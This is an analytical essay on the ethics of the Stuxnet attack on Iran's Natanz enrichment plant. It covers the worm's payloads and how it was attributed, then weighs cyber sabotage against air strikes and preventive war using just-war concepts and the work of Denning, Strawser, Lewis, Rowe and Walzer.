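# Stuxnet and the ethics of cyber sabotage as an alternative to military strikes on nuclear and AI projects

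## The attack on Natanz and the terms needed to judge it

Stuxnet is the standard example in the debate over whether software is a better way than bombs for a state to stop a rival's dangerous project. It was a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that sabotaged centrifuges at the uranium plant at Natanz in Iran, and antivirus analysts found it in 2010. Earlier, a state would have sent aircraft, or agents with explosives, to do the same job. Cyber sabotage means using software to damage, delay or spoil a rival's project, as distinct from spying on it. The alternative is a kinetic strike, an attack with physical weapons such as bombs, missiles or drones.

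People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. A government that feared where a rival's AI project was heading might try to sabotage it with software or bomb the data centre.

Any argument that relies on Stuxnet depends on what happened at Natanz, which the public knows only in part. Engineers have analyzed the code and published their findings, and journalists have interviewed anonymous officials. Their findings mostly agree, but much of the familiar story is inference.

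### Enrichment, the IR-1 and the suspicion of a bomb

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Raising the share is called enrichment. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin rotor at very high speed, so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the gas nearer the middle contains more uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an analysis by a German specialist in industrial control systems, describes each Natanz cascade of the time as 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, with each stage passing its enriched gas one way and its depleted gas the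 other. A plant that can make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators keep enriching.

Iran's main centrifuge was the IR-1. Its design came from European work of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole and resold. By Langner's account, Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably, and its rotors broke constantly. Iran seems to have lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors, which cut output to half the theoretical maximum or less. However, Iran could build IR-1s faster than they failed.

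Iran's centrifuges kept failing, so it relied on a cascade protection system to continue enrichment. Each centrifuge had valves that cut it off from the pipes when it began to vibrate, which let staff replace it while the rest kept running. Cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the surplus gas. This system was Stuxnet's first target, and Langner thinks Iran could not have sustained enrichment without it.

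Other governments suspected that Iran had a weapons programme partly because it had concealed the Natanz plant. Baezner and Robin (2018), in *Stuxnet*, report that an Iranian dissident group disclosed the plant in August 2002. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was enriching uranium there, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency began their visits. Iran's enrichment plans also seemed too large for its fuel needs. It had one power reactor, for which Russia supplied the fuel, yet President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad talked of installing 50,000 centrifuges or more. David Sanger of the New York Times reported this reasoning in June 2012, in an article that D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, excerpts as a case study for students of the laws of war. The Bush administration feared a stockpile that Iran could later enrich to bomb grade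 if its leaders made the political decision to do so, though nobody in Sanger's account claims that they had made it.

### Three layers, two payloads

Langner divides an attack like this into three layers. The top layer consists of ordinary office computers and networks, through which the worm spreads. The middle layer consists of industrial controllers, the small dedicated computers that open valves and set motor speeds. The bottom layer consists of the machines, and it is the only layer where physical damage occurs. An attacker needs a weakness at every layer, and at Natanz the weakness in the bottom layer was the rotor.

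The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, a separation called an air gap, so Stuxnet had to enter on a memory stick or on the computer of someone who worked there. The air gap also kept the attackers from steering the worm once it was inside, so they built the whole attack into the code beforehand and kept only a way to send updates.

At the controller layer, the code compared its surroundings with a stored description of its target and did damage only where the two matched. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security firm Symantec, found that the earliest known version looked for equipment in modules labelled A21 to A28, names that fit the modules at Natanz, and for the number of centrifuges per stage that Iran used. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes how later versions searched for at least 33 motor drives from two particular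 manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. These checks are the best evidence that Natanz was the target, and they do not rely on anyone's testimony.

At the bottom layer, Stuxnet had two quite different payloads. A payload is the part of a worm that does the intended damage, as distinct from the code that spreads it. The earlier payload used the plant's own protection system to damage the plant. It waited until the cascades were running steadily, which could take about a month, and then closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but could hardly get out. This raised the pressure and the stress on the rotors. McDonald and colleagues found that the code targeted six of a possible eighteen cascades.

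Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted to cause. McDonald and colleagues note that the code allowed for pressure at five times the normal level, at which the gas might solidify and ruin the equipment. Langner argues that the attackers deliberately stopped short of this, since hundreds of centrifuges failing together would have led Iranian engineers to look for a cause. On his reading, they wanted rotors to wear out early, apparently on their own. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit that follows Iran's nuclear programme, similarly explains that the attack could damage many centrifuges without destroying so many that the operator would grow suspicious. Langner's reading better fits the effort the attackers put into concealment, though it remains a guess about their intentions.

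The later payload changed the speed of the rotors and left the valves alone. According to Symantec's reconstruction, the code monitored the motor drives for about two weeks, then ran the motors too fast for fifteen minutes. After nearly four weeks of normal operation, it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them up again over fifty minutes. The fast and slow phases continued to alternate, with normal operation in between. The IR-1 normally turns at 63,000 revolutions a minute, and the fast phase called for about a third more. The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge*, an abridged edition of Langner's study, explains that the slow phase was dangerous too, because a rotor shakes as it passes through certain critical speeds below its working speed, and each passage can break it. How hard the attack pushed the rotors in practice is uncertain. In a December 2010 report that D’Ascanio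 also reprints, the Institute for Science and International Security noted that the motors may not have had time to reach the speeds the code demanded.

Operators saw normal readings during both attacks. The earlier payload recorded 21 seconds of real sensor values and played them to the control room in a loop. The later payload suspended the controller's usual program, so the stored speed values stopped updating. Because rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, a frozen number looked right on any screen that displayed it. The Langner Group stresses that this later payload did not replay recordings, but many accounts get this wrong. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) still describes weeks-old recordings playing while the rotors changed speed. The error matters little to the ethics, since in both attacks the people responsible for running the plant safely were relying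 on false information.

### The chronology

Some of the dates below come from the code or records connected with it. Others depend on the memory and candour of people who spoke to reporters. Sanger's sources took part in the operation, while *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) relied on intelligence sources.

| Date | Event | Basis |
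|---|---|---|
| 2004 | The CIA and Israel's Mossad ask the Dutch intelligence service AIVD for help | Unnamed sources, in Zetter and Modderkolk |
| 3 November 2005 | Someone registers a control server for the early version | Registration date, in McDonald and colleagues |
| 2006 | Iran resumes enrichment; officials propose a cyber operation to President George W. Bush | Sanger, in D’Ascanio |
| 15 November 2007 | An unidentified person submits a sample of the early version to a public malware-scanning service | Submission date, in McDonald and colleagues |
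| 22–23 June 2009 | The authors compile a version with the speed-changing payload, which infects its first known computer about twelve hours later | Timestamps, in Symantec |
| 4 July 2009 | The early version stops spreading | Cut-off date in the code, in McDonald and colleagues |
| 1 March and 14 April 2010 | The authors compile two more versions | Timestamps, in Symantec |
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reports the worm | Symantec |
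| 12 July 2010 | The news reaches the public | Baezner and Robin |
| 6 August 2010 | Symantec reports that the worm can rewrite industrial controllers | Symantec |
| November 2010 | Iran halts enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason; its atomic energy chief says that Westerners sent a virus to its nuclear sites | Baezner and Robin; D’Ascanio |

The start of the operation is the least certain part of its history. The participants Sanger cites say it began in 2006 with a proposal to President Bush. But the server registration is older, and the request to the AIVD is too, if the Dutch reporting is right. The registration proves only that somebody reserved an internet address, though McDonald and colleagues take it as a sign that the project was already under way. Most likely the agencies had been at work for some time before anyone presented a finished plan to Bush.

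In a second mismatch, Sanger's sources describe centrifuges spinning out of control in 2008, but the oldest version with a speed-changing payload that analysts have recovered dates from June 2009. McDonald and colleagues say that other versions existed that nobody has found, so an earlier speed attack is possible. It is equally possible that an official was loosely describing the valve attack. The sources also disagree about when Iran lost roughly a thousand centrifuges, a loss that most accounts blame on the worm.

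June 2010 is the better date for Stuxnet's discovery, based on VirusBlokAda's report, though some writers and Symantec's summary give July. VirusBlokAda had received a sample from a computer in Iran that kept restarting itself. By late September, Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines worldwide.

### Who did it, and how anyone knows

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on the finding or prove it in public. Stuxnet's code is only partial evidence of who wrote it. Symantec estimated that the work took five to ten core developers about six months, plus managers and testers, and that they needed a replica of the target's equipment. Langner was struck by how well they knew the plant. Together with the obvious motive, this evidence leaves a short list of suspects, with the United States and Israel at the top. But Sanger himself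 wrote that the forensic studies had reached no conclusion about who was responsible.

The attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel comes from officials. In Sanger's account, Bush approved an operation code-named Olympic Games, the National Security Agency and an Israeli cyber unit wrote the worm together, and the Americans tested it on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered after giving up its nuclear programme in 2003. Barack Obama continued the operation when he took office and then sped it up. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) reprints the opening of a Washington Post report by Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick that also attributes the attack to the two countries. Aanonsen, drawing largely on Sanger's books, adds that Israel was pressing for a strike on Natanz and that Bush, who liked neither the idea of supporting one nor the prospects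 of diplomacy, asked his staff for a third option.

The accounts are detailed, agree on the main point, and fit the technical evidence reasonably well, but all the officials had an interest in how the story sounded. Langner remarks that Sanger found perhaps five to ten senior people eager to boast about how clever the operation was, and such people are poor witnesses to its failures. Aanonsen calls the available sources opaque and selective. American and Israeli authorship is probable enough to reason from, but the details of who decided what, and why, are less certain.

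It took longer to learn how the worm crossed the air gap. Langner had concluded in 2013 that somebody must have carried the early version in, because it could travel only inside files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. In 2019 Zetter and Modderkolk reported that the AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic for a front company, supplied information that the worm's developers needed, and later delivered the worm. SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet* says he either loaded the code himself from a USB drive or infected the system of one of the plant's engineers. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* puts the number of intelligence sources at four, and NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear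 program* (2019) mentions British and French contributions of an unknown kind. All three outlets were relaying Zetter and Modderkolk's investigation, so they do not corroborate it. Zetter has stood by the outline, describing the attack in *About the Author* as an American and Israeli operation with Dutch help.

In January 2024 Modderkolk reported in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that the man who got inside was Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer, not an Iranian. The 2019 sources were either mistaken about him or shielding him. Langner's inference from the code, made years before any of this came out, supports the claim that there was an insider but doesn't help decide between the two identities.

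No government has acknowledged the Natanz attack the way governments usually acknowledge an air raid. Sanger wrote in 2012 that the United States had only recently acknowledged developing cyberweapons and had never admitted using them, and neither the United States nor Israel appears to have acknowledged the operation since. Ahmadinejad conceded in late 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but as of that December Iran had not said that the software was Stuxnet or that the centrifuges were at Natanz.

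### Terms from the ethics of war

Philosophers of war and lawyers have parallel sets of terms for judging attacks. Whether the legal rules covered Stuxnet is an open question, since the states involved were not openly at war; D'Ascanio poses it as an exercise without answering it. Stuxnet can still be judged in moral terms without settling the legal question.

*Discrimination* is the duty to direct an attack only at legitimate targets. It allows an air force to aim at a weapons factory but not at the homes of the factory's workers. Lawyers usually call it *distinction*.

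*Proportionality* requires that the expected harm to people and things not liable to attack, meaning those that have done nothing to lose their protection, not be excessive compared with the expected good. Bombing a plant to delay a weapon by a month would fail this test if the attacker expected the fumes to poison a nearby town. Even if every bomb hit the plant, so that the attack satisfied discrimination, it would still be disproportionate.

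*Last resort* means that a state may use force only when no less harmful course has a reasonable chance of working. A government that bombs a plant just after its owner has agreed to close it breaks this rule. A state need only try the alternatives that have a reasonable chance of working, and most disagreement in actual cases is about which ones do.

The last distinction is between pre-emptive and preventive attacks. A *pre-emptive* attack targets a threat that is about to be carried out, such as missiles whose crews are preparing to launch. A *preventive* attack targets a threat that may arise later, such as a reactor that is years from yielding material for a bomb. Pre-emption has many more defenders because the attacker has to guess less about the threat. If Sanger's sources described Washington's fears correctly, Stuxnet was preventive, because it was aimed at a stockpile that Iran might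 one day decide to enrich further.

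## The argument that sabotage by code is the lesser harm

Defenders of Stuxnet mostly set aside the problem of preventive force. They assume that somebody had good enough reason to attack Natanz, and they argue about the choice of weapon. Writers put the case in different ways, but it rests on five premises:

1. Some attack on the dangerous project is morally permissible.
2. Code can delay the project about as well as bombs can.
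3. Code harms fewer people, because the attacker can confine its effects to the target.
4. Code is less likely than bombs to start a war.
5. Using code sets no precedent whose costs outweigh these gains.

So a state that is going to attack such a project should use code.

Only premise 1 supports a right to attack. The others compare weapons, and using the better weapon can still be wrong. Suppose a government wants to cripple a neighbour's vaccine factory because it competes with the government's own, and it wipes the factory's computers instead of bombing the building. It has still wronged its neighbour, even though it chose by far the lesser harm. Much of the argument about Stuxnet treats evidence that sabotage is better than a strike as if it showed that sabotage is permissible.

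The four ranking premises don't all have to be true for code to be the lesser harm. Code that delayed a project half as long as a military strike would, but killed nobody, might still be the better choice. Together, however, the premises must favor code, and some are much easier to check than others. An attacker can test in advance how well its code recognizes the target, which is part of control of effects (how far an attacker can foresee, limit and stop what an attack does, at the target and beyond it). But nobody can test how a rival government will react or what other governments will learn from the attack.

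### A duty to prefer cyber weapons

Denning and Strawser (2014), in *Moral Cyber Weapons*, argue that a state can have a duty to use code. Strawser had earlier argued that a military must use drones instead of crewed aircraft wherever drones can do a justified job equally well, because a commander may not order a pilot to take a potentially lethal risk that gains nothing. He and Denning extend this principle to cover harm as well as risk. Whoever orders others to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that respects justice and avoids any risk or harm that doesn't serve the goal.

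In one example, soldiers have three ways of attacking an enemy unit. A large bomb would kill the unit but also burn the surrounding fields and kill some bystanders. A smaller bomb would destroy only the building the unit occupies. A third weapon would hit only the enemy soldiers. If all three would work equally well, the soldiers must use the third. If they have only the two bombs, they must use the smaller one. Whether harm is unnecessary depends on which weapons are available, so a new weapon can make it wrong to use an old one.

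Applied to code, the principle requires a military that is taking a just action to use remote cyber-attacks in place of manned kinetic attacks whenever it can do so without a significant loss of capability. Denning and Strawser claim only that code can meet this condition in limited circumstances, but they think it has real advantages. Its users can stay far away, it often kills nobody, and the victim may be able to undo the damage. Technicians can restore wiped computers from backups within hours or days, while a bombed power grid may take months or years to rebuild. (Reversibility was no part of Stuxnet's appeal, since it broke centrifuges for good.)

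The duty applies only where a military strike would be just. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic after Estonia moved a Soviet-era war memorial. Bombing the websites' servers over the memorial would have been unjustified, so on this principle the milder attack was unjustified too. The duty also does not justify imagined cyber-attacks that crash aircraft and release chlorine over cities.

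Stuxnet is a poor fit for the duty to prefer cyber weapons, even though Denning and Strawser's paper favors such weapons. They count a weapon's ability to spare bystanders as part of its capability. Stuxnet infected tens of thousands of computers that a bomb on Natanz would not have affected, so in that respect it was less capable than a bomb, and nobody had a strict duty to prefer it. Denning and Strawser add that it may still have been preferable.

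Denning and Strawser return to the question by discussing the military ethicist George Lucas, who had defended Stuxnet as a highly discriminate weapon. The payload damaged only the centrifuges it was built for, and an air strike would have done far more physical harm and probably killed people. Lucas does not count the other infected computers as harmed. Denning and Strawser do, because their owners never agreed to carry a worm, had to spend time and money removing it, and became unwitting accomplices in an attack. However, they allow that a slight harm to very many people could be preferable to a severe harm to a few, in which case Stuxnet might satisfy the duty. They decline to say how to weigh the two, which seems too cautious for the central comparison, since most people would accept a great many hours of cleaning up computers to avoid killing one person.

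Their principle does not cover the false information that Stuxnet showed the operators, because this deception has no kinetic equivalent for code to replace. They leave open the ethics of such deception.

Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the same naval school as Denning and Strawser, doubts that the harm to bystanders was so slight. His *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons* (2015) puts Stuxnet's collateral damage at $2.9 million or more, about the value of a human life in some of the economic valuations he cites. The largest items are $1 million for analyzing the worm and finding countermeasures, and $1 million for crimes that reused its methods. Cleaning up ten million infected machines adds only about $277,000, because he allows one second of a user's time for each. Ten million is a hundred times Symantec's count from September 2010, but if it is wrong, the total hardly changes.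 The other items are round guesses. Even if the estimate is right, it helps Stuxnet's defenders, since it equates the harm to the rest of the world with roughly one death. Rowe also mentions an Iranian allegation that an exploding centrifuge killed a worker, which would bring the total to the equivalent of about two deaths.

Rowe's point about reliability is a stronger objection to the argument. A bomb still works after minor changes to its target, but code works only while the target has the flaw it exploits, and a routine software update can remove that flaw. Rowe argues that this unreliability must be weighed against the lower death toll, and that it tempts attackers to overdo their attacks. Stuxnet had at least five new ways of spreading, because no single one was sure to reach Natanz. The attackers improved their chance of breaking centrifuges by letting the worm spread to more computers,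 which puts the premise about delay in conflict with the premise about confinement.

### Lewis's defence of the operation

*Cyberspace and National Security* (Siboni, 2014) reprints an essay in which James Lewis, a security analyst in Washington, defends the Stuxnet operation itself, whereas Denning and Strawser defend a principle. Lewis fully accepts premise 1, citing Iran's threats against Israel and its breaches of its nuclear commitments. He judges that sabotage teams, air strikes, missiles and occupation by ground troops would all have carried a greater risk of friendly losses, turmoil and escalation. An air raid, for example, might have ended with smoking buildings on television and a captured pilot on the streets of Tehran. He adds that the code cost less than a single fighter aircraft, and his only regret is that somebody found it so soon.

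He concedes that code carries a "less destructive payload" than other long-range weapons, so his case needs only a weaker form of premise 2. On escalation, he sees covert action as a middle course between acquiescence and open war. Denning and Strawser add that a victim may hesitate to hit back if it is unsure who attacked it, and can save face if it is able to play down the damage. Lewis denies that Stuxnet set much of a precedent. He argues that several states could already carry out such attacks but are held back by fear of a violent response, and that Stuxnet did not change this.

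His claim that there was no collateral damage is too strong, because an unwanted worm on someone's computer is itself a harm. His claim that the designers took care to avoid such damage is better supported. The checks that kept the payload idle on other machines are evidence that code can discriminate, and they give defenders of cyber weapons reason for some optimism.

### What strikes and killings have cost

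States have used airstrikes and assassinations for counterproliferation, which means stopping or delaying another state from acquiring a dangerous weapon or technology, by force if necessary. Cyber sabotage has to improve on those attacks.

The most recent figures concern Iran. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report of May 2026, gives US estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, gives the Iranian Ministry of Health's count of deaths in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026), a New York Times article, adds the losses of other countries. Fighting resumed after a preliminary peace deal in June, and *Iran says 50 killed, more than 500 injured in recent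 US attacks* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives casualty figures for part of July.

| Attack | Reported deaths | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on the Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Eleven: ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician | The reactor never ran; the effect on Iraq's weapons effort is in dispute |
| Israeli air strike on the al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | No official count; unconfirmed reports of about ten North Korean dead | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
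| Killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, 2010–2020 | Five scientists and the driver of one of them | No reliable public estimate |
| Stuxnet | None confirmed; one alleged by Iran | Disputed; "a few months" in Rowe |
| Israeli and US strikes on Iran, June 2025 | About 1,060 in Iran, by its government's count; about 30 in Israel | Time to a bomb rose from 3–6 months to about 9–12 |
| US and Israeli war on Iran, from 28 February 2026 | At least 3,468 in Iran by 8 April; 26 Israelis and 13 US troops by June | Time to a bomb unchanged as of May |
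| US attacks on Iran, 6–18 July 2026 | 50 | No estimate |

Many of these counts come from governments that were fighting the war. NIAC estimates that between 1,030 and 2,362 of the people killed in Iran in 2026 were civilians. The toll is not final, since Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) described American fears in September that the conflict could drag on or escalate. About 3,700 more people died in Lebanon, where Israel renewed its attacks as part of the wider war.

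American forces aimed mostly at conventional forces, military industry and Iran's leadership, while Israel struck a number of nuclear sites, so the 2026 figures do not measure the harm of bombing a nuclear programme alone. Still, the worst single incident, a strike that demolished a school on the first day, shows what can go wrong in an air campaign by a well-equipped military. It killed 156 people according to NIAC and at least 175 according to Iranian officials cited by The Straits Times.

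The clearest comparison for Stuxnet is a single raid, such as the one on Osirak, which killed eleven people. Sabotage by code may therefore save about a dozen lives or several thousand, depending on whether the strike it replaces would have stayed a single raid or become part of a war. Nearly all the deaths in the table come from the wars, so premise 4 matters far more than premise 3, although defenders of cyber weapons usually focus on precision.

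Bombing delays nuclear projects less than its reputation suggests. American estimates are that the strikes of June 2025 set Iran's nuclear program back by three to nine months, and that two months of war in 2026 added no further delay. Sabotage by code would not need to cause a long delay to match that.

That standard is narrow, though, because it measures how fast Iran could make one bomb if its leaders decided to race for it with what they have left. That includes some 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which international inspectors can no longer verify. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that this might still suffice for up to ten bombs after further processing. Rebuilding the industry would take much more than a few months. *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*, from the European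 Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), lists damage to many sites that made centrifuges, the probable loss of many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges in operation, and the destruction of Iran's only plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges need. Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026) reports an analysis of satellite images by the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that four to seven of the sites hit in 2026 had confirmed or possible links to making the weapon itself. Stuxnet attacked only the production of enriched uranium. A fair test of premise 2 has to use the same measure for both kinds of attack, and Stuxnet destroyed much less of Iran's nuclear industry than the strikes of 2025 did.

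Assassinating scientists kills fewer people than war does, but the attacker intends those deaths. ECFR estimates that Israel has assassinated 11 to 20 of Iran's nuclear scientists, and notes that Iran has probably trained many others. Sabotage that breaks machines and leaves the staff alive compares well with assassination, even if it delays the program no longer than the killings do.

### Whether the Osirak raid sped up Iraq's programme

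Admirers of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq lost its best source of plutonium and had no bomb when the Gulf War exposed its nuclear work in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, however, drew on Iraqi sources and found in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a weapon before the raid but had no organized programme to build one. The raid convinced Saddam Hussein that he needed such a programme. Iraq started it in secret and turned to enriching uranium at sites that inspectors did not know about. The programme's staff grew from hundreds to thousands over the following decade.

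Braut-Hegghammer also found that enrichment was the harder and slower technical route, so her account does not simply reverse the admirers' verdict. The raid closed off the reactor route and gave Iraq the motive to pursue enrichment. Nobody can know whether Iraq gained or lost time overall, because that depends on what it would have done with a working reactor watched by French engineers and international inspectors. But delaying a reactor need not delay a bomb by the same amount, and a state can become more determined to build a weapon even after losing its equipment.

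Covert sabotage may have an advantage here, because engineers who believe their machines are just unreliable have no reason to start a second programme somewhere safer. The advantage ends when they find the worm, since their government then knows it was attacked, much as Iraq's government did.

### The choice of baseline

Comparing sabotage with a strike makes sense if a strike would otherwise have happened. Denning and Strawser stipulate this by applying their duty only to an attack that is already just, and they say they are not arguing that an attack on Iran's centrifuges was just. Lewis makes the same assumption by listing only violent alternatives, which leaves out inspections, sanctions, further negotiation and waiting. Stuxnet was more harmful in the short run than any of these.

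The accounts of Israel's pressure for a strike and Bush's search for a third option do not establish what would have happened without Stuxnet. If Israel was about to bomb Natanz and held off because of the worm, it is fair to compare the worm with bombing. If Israel was partly bluffing, or if Bush would have held out against the pressure, the alternative was a few more years of sanctions and talks.

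When nobody knows what would have happened without sabotage, the sensible baseline is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose that a strike would do 100 units of harm and sabotage 5. Then, counting only the harm of the attacks, sabotage is better than doing nothing if the chance of a strike was above 5 per cent. Many people would put the chance of an Israeli attack around 2008 higher than that. This calculation leaves out the danger of the project itself, which strengthens the case for sabotage, and the chance that sabotage provokes a war, which weakens it.

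### Cheap attacks and frequent attacks

The comparison so far has been between the harms of two weapons in a single decision, but having a cyber option may also change how many attacks there are. John Arquilla, an American defence analyst who predicted cyberwar with a colleague in 1993, discusses this problem in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He places Stuxnet in the "ethically dodgy area of prevention" and fears that states will be more inclined to make preventive attacks because cyber weapons are so usable and seem so low in risk. The cyber option also weakens the principle of last resort. An air raid during negotiations would end them, but a state can use deniable code while its diplomats are still talking, and Arquilla says this happened with Stuxnet. He grants that cyberwar may kill few civilians or none, so his objection holds even if premise 3 is entirely true.

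A cyber option can raise the expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, even if sabotage does far less harm than a strike. In an invented example, a strike does 100 units of harm and sabotage does 5. Without a cyber option, a government has a 10 per cent chance of ordering a strike, so the expected harm is 10 units. With the option, it has an 80 per cent chance of using sabotage, which adds 4 units. It still has a 7 per cent chance of ordering a strike, perhaps because sabotage sometimes fails, and this adds 7. The expected harm is then 11 units.

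It rose because the government gave up so few strikes. Over 100 such cases the option prevents 3 strikes and adds 80 acts of sabotage, about 27 for each strike prevented, while a strike is only 20 times as harmful. In general, if *s* is the probability of sabotage, *h* its harm, *H* the harm of a strike and *d* the fall in the probability of a strike, the option reduces expected harm only when

*s* × *h* < *d* × *H*.

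Changing any one of the numbers far enough reverses the result:

| Number changed, with the others fixed | In the example | The option reduces harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike once the option exists | 7% | below 6% |
| Chance of sabotage | 80% | below 60% |
| Harm of each act of sabotage | 5 | below 3.75 |
| Harm of a strike | 100 | above about 133 |

Defenders can fairly object that a ratio of 20 to 1 is too low. If deaths are the unit, the war of June 2025 was more than a thousand times as harmful as Stuxnet, even if the worm killed one worker. With a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and the same probabilities, the cyber option is clearly less harmful, because preventing 3 strikes in 100 cases outweighs the harm from all the sabotage. But the same ratio makes the result very sensitive to premise 4. If having the option raised the chance of such a war by a tenth of a percentage point,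 the added harm would exceed that of all the sabotage.

The record from Iran gives only weak evidence about how many strikes sabotage prevents. No air strike hit Natanz while Stuxnet was active, as defenders of sabotage would predict, but aircraft bombed the site in 2025. Stuxnet may have delayed that attack by about 15 years, or it may have had no effect on it.

Rowe gives another reason to expect frequent use. A state gains little by stockpiling cyber weapons to deter others, because many will stop working as targets fix their software, and advertising them only prompts targets to look for flaws. In his view, a state should acquire such weapons only if it means to use them soon. That probably overstates the case, because a state can keep finding new flaws to replace those that are fixed, but it has much less reason to hurry to use a stored bomb.

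Denning and Strawser have several replies to the objection that cyber weapons make war too easy. The duty they defend covers only attacks that would be just with ordinary weapons, so it does not permit extra attacks that lack a just cause. Every new military technology raises the same worry, and they think speculation about later misuse should not override a present obligation. They also expect states to be cautious, because a victim might retaliate with something much worse than code. And some of the extra attacks may be good, because a state had just cause to act but would not risk its pilots.

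The reply about just cause describes the principle correctly, but it is less reassuring as a guide to policy. A government that can attack cheaply and in secret has less reason to examine whether its cause is just. Outsiders cannot examine it either, so the condition restrains only governments that already intend to obey it.

The point about good extra attacks is stronger than they make it, because the invented example counted only harm. If each attack, whether by code or by bomb, also does some good by delaying a dangerous weapon, and the government never uses both in the same case, the cyber option raises the number of attacks in 100 cases from 10 to 87. The 77 extra attacks need to do only about 1.3 units of good each, on average, to make up for the extra harm. They could easily do that much if the targets are building dangerous weapons and the sabotage delays them. However, the government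 would not have thought a strike worthwhile in these cases, so on average the threat is probably smaller or the evidence for it weaker. If many of the targets pose no threat, most of the extra attacks do no good, however precise the code is.

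## Whether a preventive attack was permissible at all

Premise 1, that some attack on the dangerous project is permissible, is far from obvious in the case of Natanz. The plant was enriching uranium mostly to reactor-grade levels, and neither of the suspected attackers was openly at war with Iran.

### The case for a just cause and the case against it

Iran's adversaries based much of their argument on its conduct. Iran had concealed its enrichment plant at Natanz until dissidents exposed it, and its second plant, at Fordow, became public only in September 2009. The UN Security Council required Iran to suspend all enrichment in July 2006 and imposed sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching. Roscini (2014), in *Cyber Operations as Nuclear Counterproliferation Measures*, concludes that Stuxnet was illegal but treats Iran's breach of the Council's resolutions as beyond dispute.

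The argument also rests on the dangers of an Iranian bomb, which could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a day. Even if Iran never used it, Iran could support armed groups abroad with less fear of retaliation, and its neighbours might build bombs in response. Attacking a state that already has a nuclear weapon is extremely dangerous, so an adversary that waits for proof may wait too long.

But Iran also had rights under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which it ratified in 1970. The treaty forbids Iran to manufacture nuclear weapons but recognizes an "inalienable" right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Roscini leaves open whether the Security Council can take that right away. He adds that if "manufacture" means designing and building warheads, there was no evidence as of 2013 that Iran had done it. Iran may well have broken its inspection agreement with the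 International Atomic Energy Agency, but that is a much smaller offence than building a bomb. In late 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003 while keeping the option open.

The concealment supports suspicion but does not prove it. A government that only wants to fuel reactors has little reason to hide a plant unless it fears an attack like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

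### How far ahead of a threat a state may act

The American philosopher Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, thinks a state may strike before an attack is imminent if its enemy shows a clear intent to injure it, is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. His example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. He does not think a state may go to war merely to stop a rival from growing stronger.

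Iran fits this test poorly. It was preparing something, and waiting carried a risk. But the evidence of its intent was mostly its leaders' threats against Israel, and Walzer holds that boasts and threats are not enough by themselves.

In *Permissible Preventive Cyber Warfare*, a lecture at Oxford, Lucas (2011) uses Walzer's conditions to defend some preventive cyberattacks. In his summary, a state may act when it has worked hard to remove a real threat, the effort is getting nowhere, and waiting will only make matters worse. The summary leaves out Walzer's requirement of a manifest intent to injure, the condition Iran was least likely to meet. Without it, the test covers many more cases, including most states that are secretly acquiring a dangerous technology.

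James Cook, a colonel who headed the philosophy department at the US Air Force Academy, sets a much stricter limit. In *‘Cyberation’ and Just War Doctrine*, Cook (2010) writes that a just-war thinker might accept a strike like Israel's in 1967 but reject attacks on vague dangers at an unspecified future date, such as the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He grants that another just-war thinker could disagree, but insists that the disagreement would not be about the weapon. Just-war principles mostly concern effects, so a first strike that would be wrong with aircraft would also be wrong with code.

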